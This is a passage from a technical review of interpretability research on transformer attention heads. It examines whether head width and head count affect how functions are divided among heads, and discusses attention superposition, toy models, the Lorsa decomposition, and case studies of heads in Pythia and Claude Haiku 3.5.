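Three heads are enough to keep the two tasks apart, provided that the similarity scores are small. For each task, the weights on the heads' outputs must sum to zero so that the unwanted 1s cancel. With two heads, the weights must have the form (a, −a), so the weights for the two tasks are multiples of each other, and the model can't use different input entries for each task. With three heads, one task can have weights like (1, −1, 0) and the other (0, 1, −1), which are not multiples of each other.

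These results support the explanation that heads share tasks because there are too few of them. The heads stopped sharing tasks once there were enough of them, although each still had full width. The four-head model is also evidence against the idea that training always uses spare capacity, because each head ignored two of the six entries. In a related experiment with a single task, He and colleagues found that one head in a four-head model sometimes shrank to almost nothing.

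However, this model had nothing else to learn. A language model can probably always lower its loss a little by learning another function, so it benefits more from spare capacity. He and colleagues also didn't vary the width, so their experiment can't rule out that narrower heads would have shared less. Their heads also work with small scores, for which the softmax is almost linear. Combining functions as the three-head model does may be harder in a language model, where attention is often concentrated on one or two tokens.

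### Four to sixteen heads in a language model

Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, varied the number of heads in small language models with a total head width of 512. They trained the models on teaching materials for grade schools and measured how much the heads differed from each other. For each head, they averaged its attention patterns over many texts to get a vector a_h. The specialization score is the average over all pairs of different heads of

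1 − (a_i · a_j) / (‖a_i‖ ‖a_j‖)

It is 0 if all heads have the same average pattern and 1 if no two patterns overlap. The table also gives the average entropy of the attention patterns, which is lower when attention is more concentrated.

| Heads | Head width (512 / heads) | Loss | Specialization | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 128 | 2.86 | 0.42 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 85.3 | 2.84 | 0.51 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 64 | 2.82 | 0.64 | 2.6 |
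| 12 | 42.7 | 2.81 | 0.78 | 2.3 |
| 16 | 32 | 2.80 | 0.85 | 2.1 |

With more and narrower heads, the score doubled and the loss fell slightly. Kerce and Fox recommend at least 8 heads for models that people want to interpret, and a head width of at least 32. The score doesn't measure how many functions a head has, so this result doesn't show that wide heads have several functions and narrow heads have one.

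Suppose one head matches brackets and tracks line breaks, while another links pronouns to names and copies dates. The score is 1 if they attend to different places, even though each head has two functions. If two heads both attend to the previous token, but one copies its grammatical role and the other its spelling, the score is 0 despite each head having a single, different function. Averaging over texts can also make the attention of two heads that attend to different content look spread out, because the content appears in different places in each text.

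The fall in entropy could also raise the score by itself. If Kerce and Fox used natural logarithms, an entropy of 3.2 corresponds to attention spread evenly over about 25 tokens, and 2.1 to about 8. If each head attended to 25 random tokens out of 100, any two heads would overlap by about a quarter, for a score of 0.75. With 8 random tokens each, the score would be 0.92, and the heads would seem more specialized only because their attention was more concentrated.

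The architecture makes it harder to apply the result to ordinary transformers. Kerce and Fox split each token's vector into one part that only attention updates and another that only feed-forward layers update. In these experiments, they also replaced the value and output matrices with small tables of numbers. They cut the token's vector into as many blocks as heads, and each head can copy only a weighted sum of these blocks. Unlike an ordinary head, it can't learn to copy some directions within a block and ignore others. Each head has 4 weights for choosing what to copy in a 4-head model and 16 in a 16-head model, so adding heads also gives each head more choice.

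The reported setup is also inconsistent. A total width of 512 can't be divided evenly among 6 or 12 heads. The paper's standard model has a width of 516, which divides evenly among 4, 6 and 12 heads but not among 8 or 16. The models therefore can't all have had the stated width, though the differences are probably too small to matter.

A more serious problem is that the reported losses are inconsistent. The table above gives a loss of 2.84 for the six-head model, but in a separate comparison Kerce and Fox report 2.48 for what seems to be the same model, with the same vocabulary size and number of training epochs. This gap of 0.36 is six times the difference in loss between 4 and 16 heads. Either some unreported setting differs or one of the figures is wrong. In both cases, the small improvement in loss is weak evidence that more heads help.

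Kerce and Fox also measured a specific function, which is more informative than comparing average patterns. They checked how often each head attends most strongly to the word that a pronoun or description refers to. In a model whose heads could not mix their values and outputs, one head did so 48.3% of the time. In an ordinary version with free mixing, several heads each did so 25–30% of the time. So restricting how heads exchange information seems to concentrate this function in one head. But the two models differed in mixing, not width, and the comparison doesn't show what else the specialized head does.

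Because the models with 4 to 16 heads all had the same total width, the wider heads would have more functions under either explanation. Even a perfect count of functions in these models would therefore not answer the main question.

### Separating width from head count

Kadem and Zheng write that larger models pack more functions into each head, but they cite no evidence for this. If they are right, width is probably not the main reason, since larger models usually have more heads of the same width. For each head to take on more functions, the total number of functions would have to grow faster than the number of heads.

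Studies that vary head width at a fixed head count haven't measured how many functions each head performs. Bhojanapalli and colleagues varied width and head count separately but reported only accuracy and perplexity. Tokui and colleagues used a fixed budget and counted the heads that perform retrieval, but they didn't count those heads' other functions.

A suitable experiment would train a grid of models that differ in both respects. The table shows the width budget of each model:

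| Head count | Width 32 | Width 64 | Width 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
| 16 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| 32 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 |

All nine models would have the same model width, number of layers and training data. Each row is a fixed-count comparison, and each column shows the effect of adding heads of the same width. The three models with a budget of 1,024 form a fixed-budget comparison. If heads take on more functions when they have spare width, the number of functions per head should rise from left to right. If functions share heads because there are too few heads, the number should fall from top to bottom and change little within a row. Both effects could occur together, and the grid would show which is larger.

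The wider models in each row have more parameters, and may learn more functions simply because they are larger. Shrinking their feed-forward layers to keep the total number of parameters the same would partly correct for this. Counting the distinct functions in the whole model would also help. If widening the heads raised that count and the average number of functions per head by the same proportion, the model would have learned more functions, but its heads would not have become more likely to share any given set of them. Each setting would need several training runs, since He and colleagues found that even a tiny model can divide tasks among its heads differently from run to run.

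The hardest part is counting functions without favoring one width. Clusters of queries or keys are easier to tell apart in 128 dimensions than in 32, so a method based on clusters might find more functions in wide heads even if the true number is the same. Inspecting ten autoencoder features per head limits the count to ten.

A fairer method would start with a fixed list of behaviors, such as copying repeated text, matching brackets and joining the parts of a split word. Researchers would ablate each head only at the tokens where a behavior should occur, and count the behaviors that get worse. They would have to stop later heads from compensating, as Tan and colleagues did, or they would miss functions that those heads can take over. The list would leave out behaviors nobody has thought of, but heads of every width would be tested on the same behaviors.

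A smaller version of the experiment could use the regression tasks of He and colleagues. A model with four heads and six tasks would have too few heads to give each task its own pair, so some tasks would have to share heads. One could then widen the heads step by step and count the tasks each one serves. Repeating this with twelve heads would allow every task its own pair. If heads still took on more tasks as they widened, a shortage of heads could not be the reason.

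## Are narrow heads easier to interpret?

A single narrow head is easier to describe than a wide one, but a layer of narrow heads may be no easier to understand, because it contains more heads and a function that fits into one wide head may take several narrow ones. Nobody seems to have tested this by training models that differ only in how they divide a fixed budget among heads, then comparing how well people can explain them. Most of the evidence comes from attempts to rewrite the heads of trained models as many simpler units. The most successful attempts simplified what each unit copies but kept the queries and keys as wide as before.

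### Reading a head of width 1

Four vectors, a, b, c and d, fully describe a head of width 1. The score between tokens i and j is

(a · x_i) × (b · x_j)

and the head adds the vector d to token i, multiplied by the weighted average of c · x_j over the attended tokens. In a head for the phrase "keep … in mind", a would respond to "in", b and c would respond to "keep", and d would promote "mind".

The score of a wider head is a sum of such products, and there is more than one way to separate them. Let p and q be the two entries of a query in a head of width 2, and r and s the two entries of a key. The score is pr + qs, but

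pr + qs = ½(p + q)(r + s) + ½(p − q)(r − s)

so p + q and p − q describe the same head equally well. If p detects surnames and q detects closing brackets, each of the new entries responds to both. A researcher who happens to start from the second description sees two confusing entries instead of two simple ones. In a head of width 1, only the scale of the vectors is arbitrary.

Narrow heads also give researchers less to look up. Luger and colleagues describe token vectors using a dictionary of 10 million features. In a head of width 1, each feature has one number on the query side and one on the key side, so two ranked lists show what the head responds to. In a head of width 128, each feature has 128 numbers per side, and the head's response depends on how they combine. Researchers therefore examine pairs of features, of which there are 100 trillion possible.

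However, even a head of width 1 can have more than one function. Like a neuron, it can respond to several unrelated features and write in the same direction for all of them.

Narrow heads are also more numerous. With a width budget of 4,096, a layer has 32 heads of width 128 or 4,096 heads of width 1. Between two neighboring layers, there are then 1,024 pairs of heads that might work together at width 128 and about 16.8 million at width 1. The number of attention parameters is the same, so narrowing the heads moves some of the complexity in the weights from inside the heads to the connections between them, rather than removing it.

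### Three functions in two heads

Attention superposition makes these connections especially hard to follow. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) gives a small theoretical example in which two heads, X and Y, perform three functions. For instance, suppose a text mentions France and ends with a question about its capital, language or currency. The correct answers are A ("Paris"), B ("French") and C ("euro"). Whenever X attends to "France", it writes A + 2B − 2C, and whenever Y does, it writes A − 2B + 2C.

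| Question | Heads that attend to "France" | Total output | Strongest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | X and Y | 2A | Paris |
| Language | X | A + 2B − 2C | French |
| Currency | Y | A − 2B + 2C | euro |

The right answer always has the highest score, although the second and third rows also contain an unwanted A. If these are the only possible answers and the numbers are their scores before a softmax, the right answer gets a probability of 79% in the first row and 72% in the other two. Tripling the size of both heads' outputs raises these probabilities to more than 99% and about 95%, respectively, so the interference need not lower the right answer's probability by much.

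Studying either head alone would be misleading. X looks like a head for languages, and its contribution to "Paris" looks like noise. Ablating Y on a question about the capital makes the model output "French". The model can name the capital even though no head has capitals as its main function.

Each head in this example writes in only one direction, so even heads with the simplest possible outputs can hide a function. Widening the OV circuits would not help, because the attended token is always "France". If the questions made the heads attend to different tokens, a wider head could write separate content for each token, and the functions would no longer need to overlap.

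### Toy models of attention superposition

Jermyn, Olah and Henighan reported the first trained example in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*. They trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain *skip-trigrams* appeared unusually often. The skip-trigram "0 … 1 → 4", for example, means that 4 follows 1 if 0 appeared earlier. The patterns all required attention to the same earlier token but required different predictions, as in "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", so one head could not handle several of them without errors. When there were more patterns than heads, the models spread each pattern over at least two heads.

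Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) withdrew part of this interpretation. Conerly, Jermyn and Olah had found that two heads are enough for a large number of such patterns, with no error at all. Suppose the patterns are "0 … 1 → 4" and "0 … 2 → 5":

- The first head always attends to the current token and promotes its answer, so 1 promotes 4 and 2 promotes 5.
- The second head attends to 0 if it is present and then adds nothing. If 0 is absent, it attends to the current token and subtracts exactly what the first head added.

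The answer therefore remains only if 0 is present. Trained models don't separate the two roles this neatly, and each head handles part of the list. But the task didn't require more functions than the heads could hold, and the researchers were no longer sure that "attention head superposition" was the right description. A comment on the post *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* calls this a cautionary tale, because an algorithm that uses several heads together may just be one that researchers don't yet understand.

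The two-head solution also depends on head width. If n tokens each have a separate answer and the cancellation is exact, each head's OV circuit needs n independent directions. With narrower heads, the tokens would have to be split among more heads, or the output would contain errors.

The post describes a different task, in which a model must attend to several earlier tokens. The information one head copies from a token must then depend on tokens that this head doesn't attend to. A two-head model solved the task perfectly using nested if–else rules and interference between the heads.

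A later model in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) is closer to superposition in the original sense. Jermyn, Olah and Conerly created five artificial heads with random sparse attention patterns and OV circuits, then trained a model with only two heads to reproduce their combined output. The five functions formed a geometry much like that of features in *Toy Models of Superposition*. When the OV circuits were dense, with few zero entries, the model usually showed no sign of superposition. This may be because functions that change many entries of the output interfere with each other more often.

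This model shows that compression can be beneficial, but not that real heads can achieve it. The model was given the five attention patterns and learned only how to mix them linearly. A real head has to produce its pattern from queries and keys, and the softmax doesn't allow negative attention weights.

### Looking for it in trained models

Factual recall looked like a good place to find attention superposition, because a language model knows many more kinds of facts than it has heads. This originally motivated Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, who mainly studied Pythia-2.8B. Heads can only combine as in the France example if they switch on and off depending on the question.

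Many heads responded to only part of the prompt. Some attended to the subject and promoted facts about it, whether or not they were relevant. One of these promoted "basketball" even when the prompt was about Michael Jordan's country. Others attended to words such as "country" and promoted many countries, regardless of the subject. For a prompt about the Colosseum's country, the first kind promotes words like "Rome" and "Italy", and the second promotes words like "Spain" and "Italy", so "Italy" scores highest when the model adds their outputs. Other heads did both, and feed-forward layers also promoted answers of the right type. Recall therefore involves many components, but a researcher can describe each one's contribution separately. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that their picture of superposition did not hold for this task.

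They still saw some reason to expect it elsewhere. Models often have several heads that seem to do the same thing, and some that do the opposite, such as heads that promote a name and others that suppress it. These heads may be parts of one function, but they could also be backups or separate corrections, and their existence alone doesn't show which.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found more suggestive evidence in a two-layer attention-only transformer. The model sees two labelled handwritten characters and then has to label a third. By the end of training, it attends to whichever of the two labels belongs to the third character and copies it. To find the right label, it has to store the labels of 12,800 character classes, and each layer has only eight heads of width 8.

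Averaged over many inputs, each second-layer head put about 80% of its attention on the correct label, but the heads differed considerably on individual inputs. Singh and colleagues then sharpened one head's attention by lowering its softmax temperature. This improved the head's performance when it was the only active head in the layer, but often made the model worse when all eight were active. Each head's imperfect attention therefore seems adapted to what the other heads do.

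The result also fits a simpler explanation, in which the heads' contributions to each label add up and stronger attention makes a head's contribution larger. Suppose three heads contribute 0.2, 0.2 and −0.3 to the correct label's lead over the wrong one, for a total of 0.1. If sharpening the third head's attention doubles its contribution to −0.6, the total becomes −0.2 and the answer is wrong. Singh and colleagues describe their interpretation as somewhat speculative. They also did not vary head width, so their experiment can't show whether wider heads would have worked more independently.

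### Replacing a layer with simpler units

A more direct test is to replace a layer's heads. Researchers train a new layer of many simple units to produce the same outputs as the original. If a few active units per token are enough to match the original, and people can understand each unit, then simple parts can describe the original layer even if its own heads are confusing. If the outputs match poorly, the units may be too simple.

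The interpretability team at Anthropic tried this with an *attention replacement layer*, which contains many heads and a penalty that favors low-rank circuits. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary results from 2025, recommend a penalty for each head of

(‖W_QK‖ × ‖W_OV‖)^β, with β between ½ and 1

where ‖·‖ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. This penalty doesn't simply make every head as narrow as possible. Let β be 0.75 and all nonzero singular values be 1. Two unrelated skip-trigrams cost (2 × 2)^0.75 = 2.8 in one head but only 1 + 1 = 2 in separate heads, so it is cheaper to separate them. Now consider a copying function with a QK circuit of rank 8 and an OV circuit of rank 8. In one head, it costs (8 × 8)^0.75 = 22.6. Dividing the OV circuit among eight heads, each with the full QK circuit, costs 8 × 8^0.75 = 38, so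 it is cheaper to keep the function together.

The method found some heads for specific skip-trigrams and others that seemed to copy repeated text, but the results were always somewhat messy. Large numbers of heads were hard to train efficiently, and the team had to choose many settings without a clear measure for comparing the results. Jermyn and colleagues think the approach could probably work, but they moved on to simpler experiments that each tested one part of the problem.

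In one of these, Jermyn and colleagues trained 100,000 features to reproduce the output of one layer in an 18-layer transformer. Each feature reads one quantity from the attended tokens and writes in one direction. Its attention pattern is a weighted combination of the patterns of the layer's original heads. For comparison, they also trained a version in which each feature had to use a single head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features more often attended between seemingly unrelated tokens. They regard this as moderate evidence for attention superposition.

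Jermyn and colleagues also tried to explain attention patterns using QK circuits of rank 1. Each unit detected one property in the query and one in the key, and the sum of all units had to reproduce the original head's scores. Some units were easy to understand, such as one that continued repeated surnames. But they could not reproduce the patterns accurately while keeping the number of active units well below the head width. About 1,000 units accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more did not reduce the error. They suspect that a reasonable number of rank-1 units may be unable to explain attention patterns, and they turned to units of higher rank.

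### Lorsa

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, avoided this problem by narrowing only the OV circuit. Their method, Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), replaces each attention layer with thousands of heads that each write in one direction. For each token, only the heads with the strongest response contribute to the output. To limit the number of parameters, groups of heads share a QK circuit as wide as those in the original model.

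| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Active Lorsa heads per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate QK circuits in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |
| Width of each QK circuit (original and Lorsa) | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters per layer, original | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters per layer, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

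Many of these heads have narrow, recognizable functions. In Pythia-160M, one attends to a number and helps predict the next number, and another copies the word "you" from an earlier phrase. To test such descriptions systematically, He, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o describe each head from examples and then use the description to predict the head's behavior on other text. In 24 comparisons with sparse autoencoder features across the layers of Pythia-160M, Lorsa heads scored significantly higher in six and significantly lower in three, and the other 15 showed no significant difference. By this measure, Lorsa heads are about as easy to understand as autoencoder features.

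The arithmetic heads in Llama-3.1-8B show both a benefit and a drawback of such simple units. For "36+62=", three Lorsa heads together identify the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Three more heads identify 62 in a similar way. Each head is easy to describe, but one has to look at several together to see the operation that a person would call "copy the first number".

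The experiments with narrower QK circuits come closest to testing head width. He, Wang and colleagues held the number of parameters fixed, so they used more QK circuits when they made each one narrower. Once the circuits became narrower than those in the original model, the replacement became much less accurate, despite having more circuits. This agrees with the failure of Anthropic's rank-1 QK units and with the theoretical result that comparing tokens can require many directions.

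Lorsa also missed about 11% of the variance in the layer's output in one test on Pythia-160M. Heads that share a QK circuit are not fully independent, and most of the thousands of heads never become active. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) may partly explain this. It reports that the combined output of a layer's heads has a low-rank structure, which it presents as a challenge for methods that learn large dictionaries of directions. If the outputs lie mostly in a small subspace, many of the directions in a large dictionary may capture little of the variance.

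### Is there a confirmed example?

He, Wang and colleagues also used Lorsa to look for attention superposition. For each Lorsa head in Pythia-160M, they counted how many original heads it takes to account for 90% of its output. They write in the main text that about 25% of Lorsa heads span several original heads. In the appendix, they put the total at about half, with a quarter coming mainly from two original heads and a quarter from three or more. The two figures conflict unless the 25% refers to only one of these groups.

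In May 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that they suspected some functions were spread across heads but had no confirmed example in a real language model. A year earlier, though, Anthropic's own team had reported "significant evidence" of attention superposition. The two statements are compatible because the earlier work, like Lorsa, relied on statistics over many learned units, while Luger and colleagues want one case worked out in detail.

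They say two kinds of case would persuade them. One is a behavior that makes little sense in any single head but becomes clear when researchers examine a few heads together. The other is a function hidden in the weak responses of many heads, each of which seems to do something else when it responds strongly. "Paris" in the France example is close to the second kind. Heads that jointly compute something complex don't count if each head can be understood by itself.

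By this standard, many of the units that Lorsa counts would not qualify either. The output of the "you" unit comes almost equally from two original heads, but both copy repeated text, so a researcher could understand either head without the other. A unit would also span two heads if those heads duplicated each other's work. Because of the 90% threshold, even a unit that gets 85% of its output from one head counts as spanning at least two.

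Anthropic's comparison with single-head features has a similar weakness. A feature that can add and subtract attention patterns is more flexible than one limited to a single pattern, so it could fit better even if the original functions are not spread across heads. One of the Lorsa experiments suggests that the advantage may be modest. When He, Wang and colleagues fixed the QK circuits to those of the original heads, the unexplained variance rose only from 11.3% to 12.4%, so units based on the original attention patterns explained the output almost as well as units that learned their own.

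The statistics are reasonable evidence that single heads are often the wrong units for an explanation. They are weaker evidence for attention superposition, because cooperation and duplication can produce the same numbers. Some units may also span layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the value vectors of two layers together, and it needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error. Changing head width within each layer would not unite functions that are spread across layers.

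### Functions that need many directions

Some functions that are simple to state may be impossible to fit into a narrow head. Luger and colleagues describe a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends from a country to places that don't belong to it. They tested it on 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the five is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

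To attend to the place that doesn't belong, a head must give each country a low score with its own cities and higher scores with all other cities. A head of width 1 can't do this even for three countries with one city each, because the city with the middle key never gets the lowest or highest score. With more countries, the head needs more directions to keep them apart, but the same short description still fits what it does.

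This head is also hard to understand for a reason unrelated to width. In a text about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. A narrower head that responded to the same information would look just as strange to someone who saw only the words.

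Units that write in one direction have a related problem. A head that performs *succession* turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "Tuesday" into "Wednesday". A unit with a rank-1 OV circuit can promote "Tuesday", but it can't promote whichever day comes next. Lorsa therefore has to divide succession among many units, including one in Pythia-160M that promotes "Four" and "Five". It also has separate units for copying last names, abbreviations and words in Italian. Luger and colleagues argue that copying and succession might make more sense as single functions of higher rank. Other methods that explain a layer's output through single directions, including sparse autoencoders, have the same problem.

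This division can be useful. A researcher who wants to know why a model wrote "you" may learn more from a unit for that word than from a general copying head. But a list of units for individual words doesn't by itself show the rule they share, and may not predict anything about a word that isn't on the list.

### The answer-selection head

The hardest case is a head in the middle layers of Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier research had found that this head helps answer multiple-choice questions by attending to the correct option and copying its label. Luger and colleagues looked at where the head was most active in ordinary text and found no multiple-choice questions among the top examples. The head also seemed to help classify the sentiment of a text and follow a dialogue between two speakers.

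In every example examined, the OV circuit copied content from the attended token. The QK circuit matched a token where the model was about to produce some kind of content with an earlier token marked as relevant. But the features differed each time. For instance, the feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question never occurred together with the key-side feature for sentiment.

The head may have one general function, such as "find the relevant content and repeat it", or many functions that happen to follow the same template. Luger and colleagues tentatively favor the first, because the head's queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud, while those of the line-width head fell into separate clusters. The head's key matrix also maps the feature for "correct answer" close to other features for relevant content, even though it is nearly at right angles to them in the token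 vectors.

If they are right, the function probably needs a high rank, mainly because copying many kinds of content takes many output directions. A single key direction might be enough to mark something as relevant, though the QK circuit may need several when a text contains more than one relevant item, such as the names of two speakers. Narrower heads would divide this function into parts, perhaps one for answer labels and another for names. Each part would be easier to describe, but it would be harder to see that they follow a common rule.

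If the head instead has many functions, dividing it would be right. Luger and colleagues can't yet tell whether it does, because they have examined only a handful of examples and don't have a description precise enough to test. One possible test would be to write a general description using only some of the tasks. If it predicted the head's attention on the others, that would favor a single function.

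### Training width and explanation width

The width of a model's heads and the width of the units used to explain them are separate choices. Lorsa explains heads of width 64 using units that have QK circuits of width 64 and OV circuits of width 1. This doesn't change the original model, so units that are too narrow make only the explanation worse. But training a model with heads that are too narrow may make the model itself worse at tasks such as retrieving information from long texts.

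There may be no single best width for explanations either. Jermyn and colleagues grouped their features by which heads they used, assuming that a function with several output directions would appear as a group of features with similar attention patterns. The group sizes varied smoothly over a wide range, whereas the team had expected many small groups for skip-trigrams and a few large ones for copying. This suggests that functions need very different numbers of output directions, and the team sees value in methods that allow units of different widths. An ordinary transformer gives all heads in a layer the same width, so it can't match this range.

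An accurate replacement also doesn't prove that the original model works the same way. *Gated Attention Blocks* describes a replacement for small models trained on skip-trigrams like those in Anthropic's first experiment. The replacement assigned each pattern to a single head. But Conerly, Jermyn and Olah had shown that two heads can solve this kind of task by canceling each other's outputs. In a model that does this, one head per pattern is a convenient description of the model's behavior but not of its mechanism.

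Researchers could test whether training with narrow heads helps by training several models with the same total head width but different numbers of heads, then applying the same replacement method to each. They would compare how many units each model needs for a given accuracy and how many of the original heads each unit spans. As heads get narrower, more units should correspond to a single head if narrow heads are easier to interpret, but units should span more heads if narrowing mainly breaks functions up.

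Further training may also make a model easier to understand without changing its head width. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a method that penalizes attention connections while keeping the original loss. In models with up to 7 billion parameters, about 0.4% of the connections were enough. If a connection is a pair of tokens in one head, this leaves an average of about two attended tokens per position in a text of 1,000 tokens. The parts of the model responsible for particular tasks also involved far fewer heads and feed-forward layers, with up to 100 times fewer connections between them. Much of what makes attention hard to follow may therefore come from unnecessary connections.
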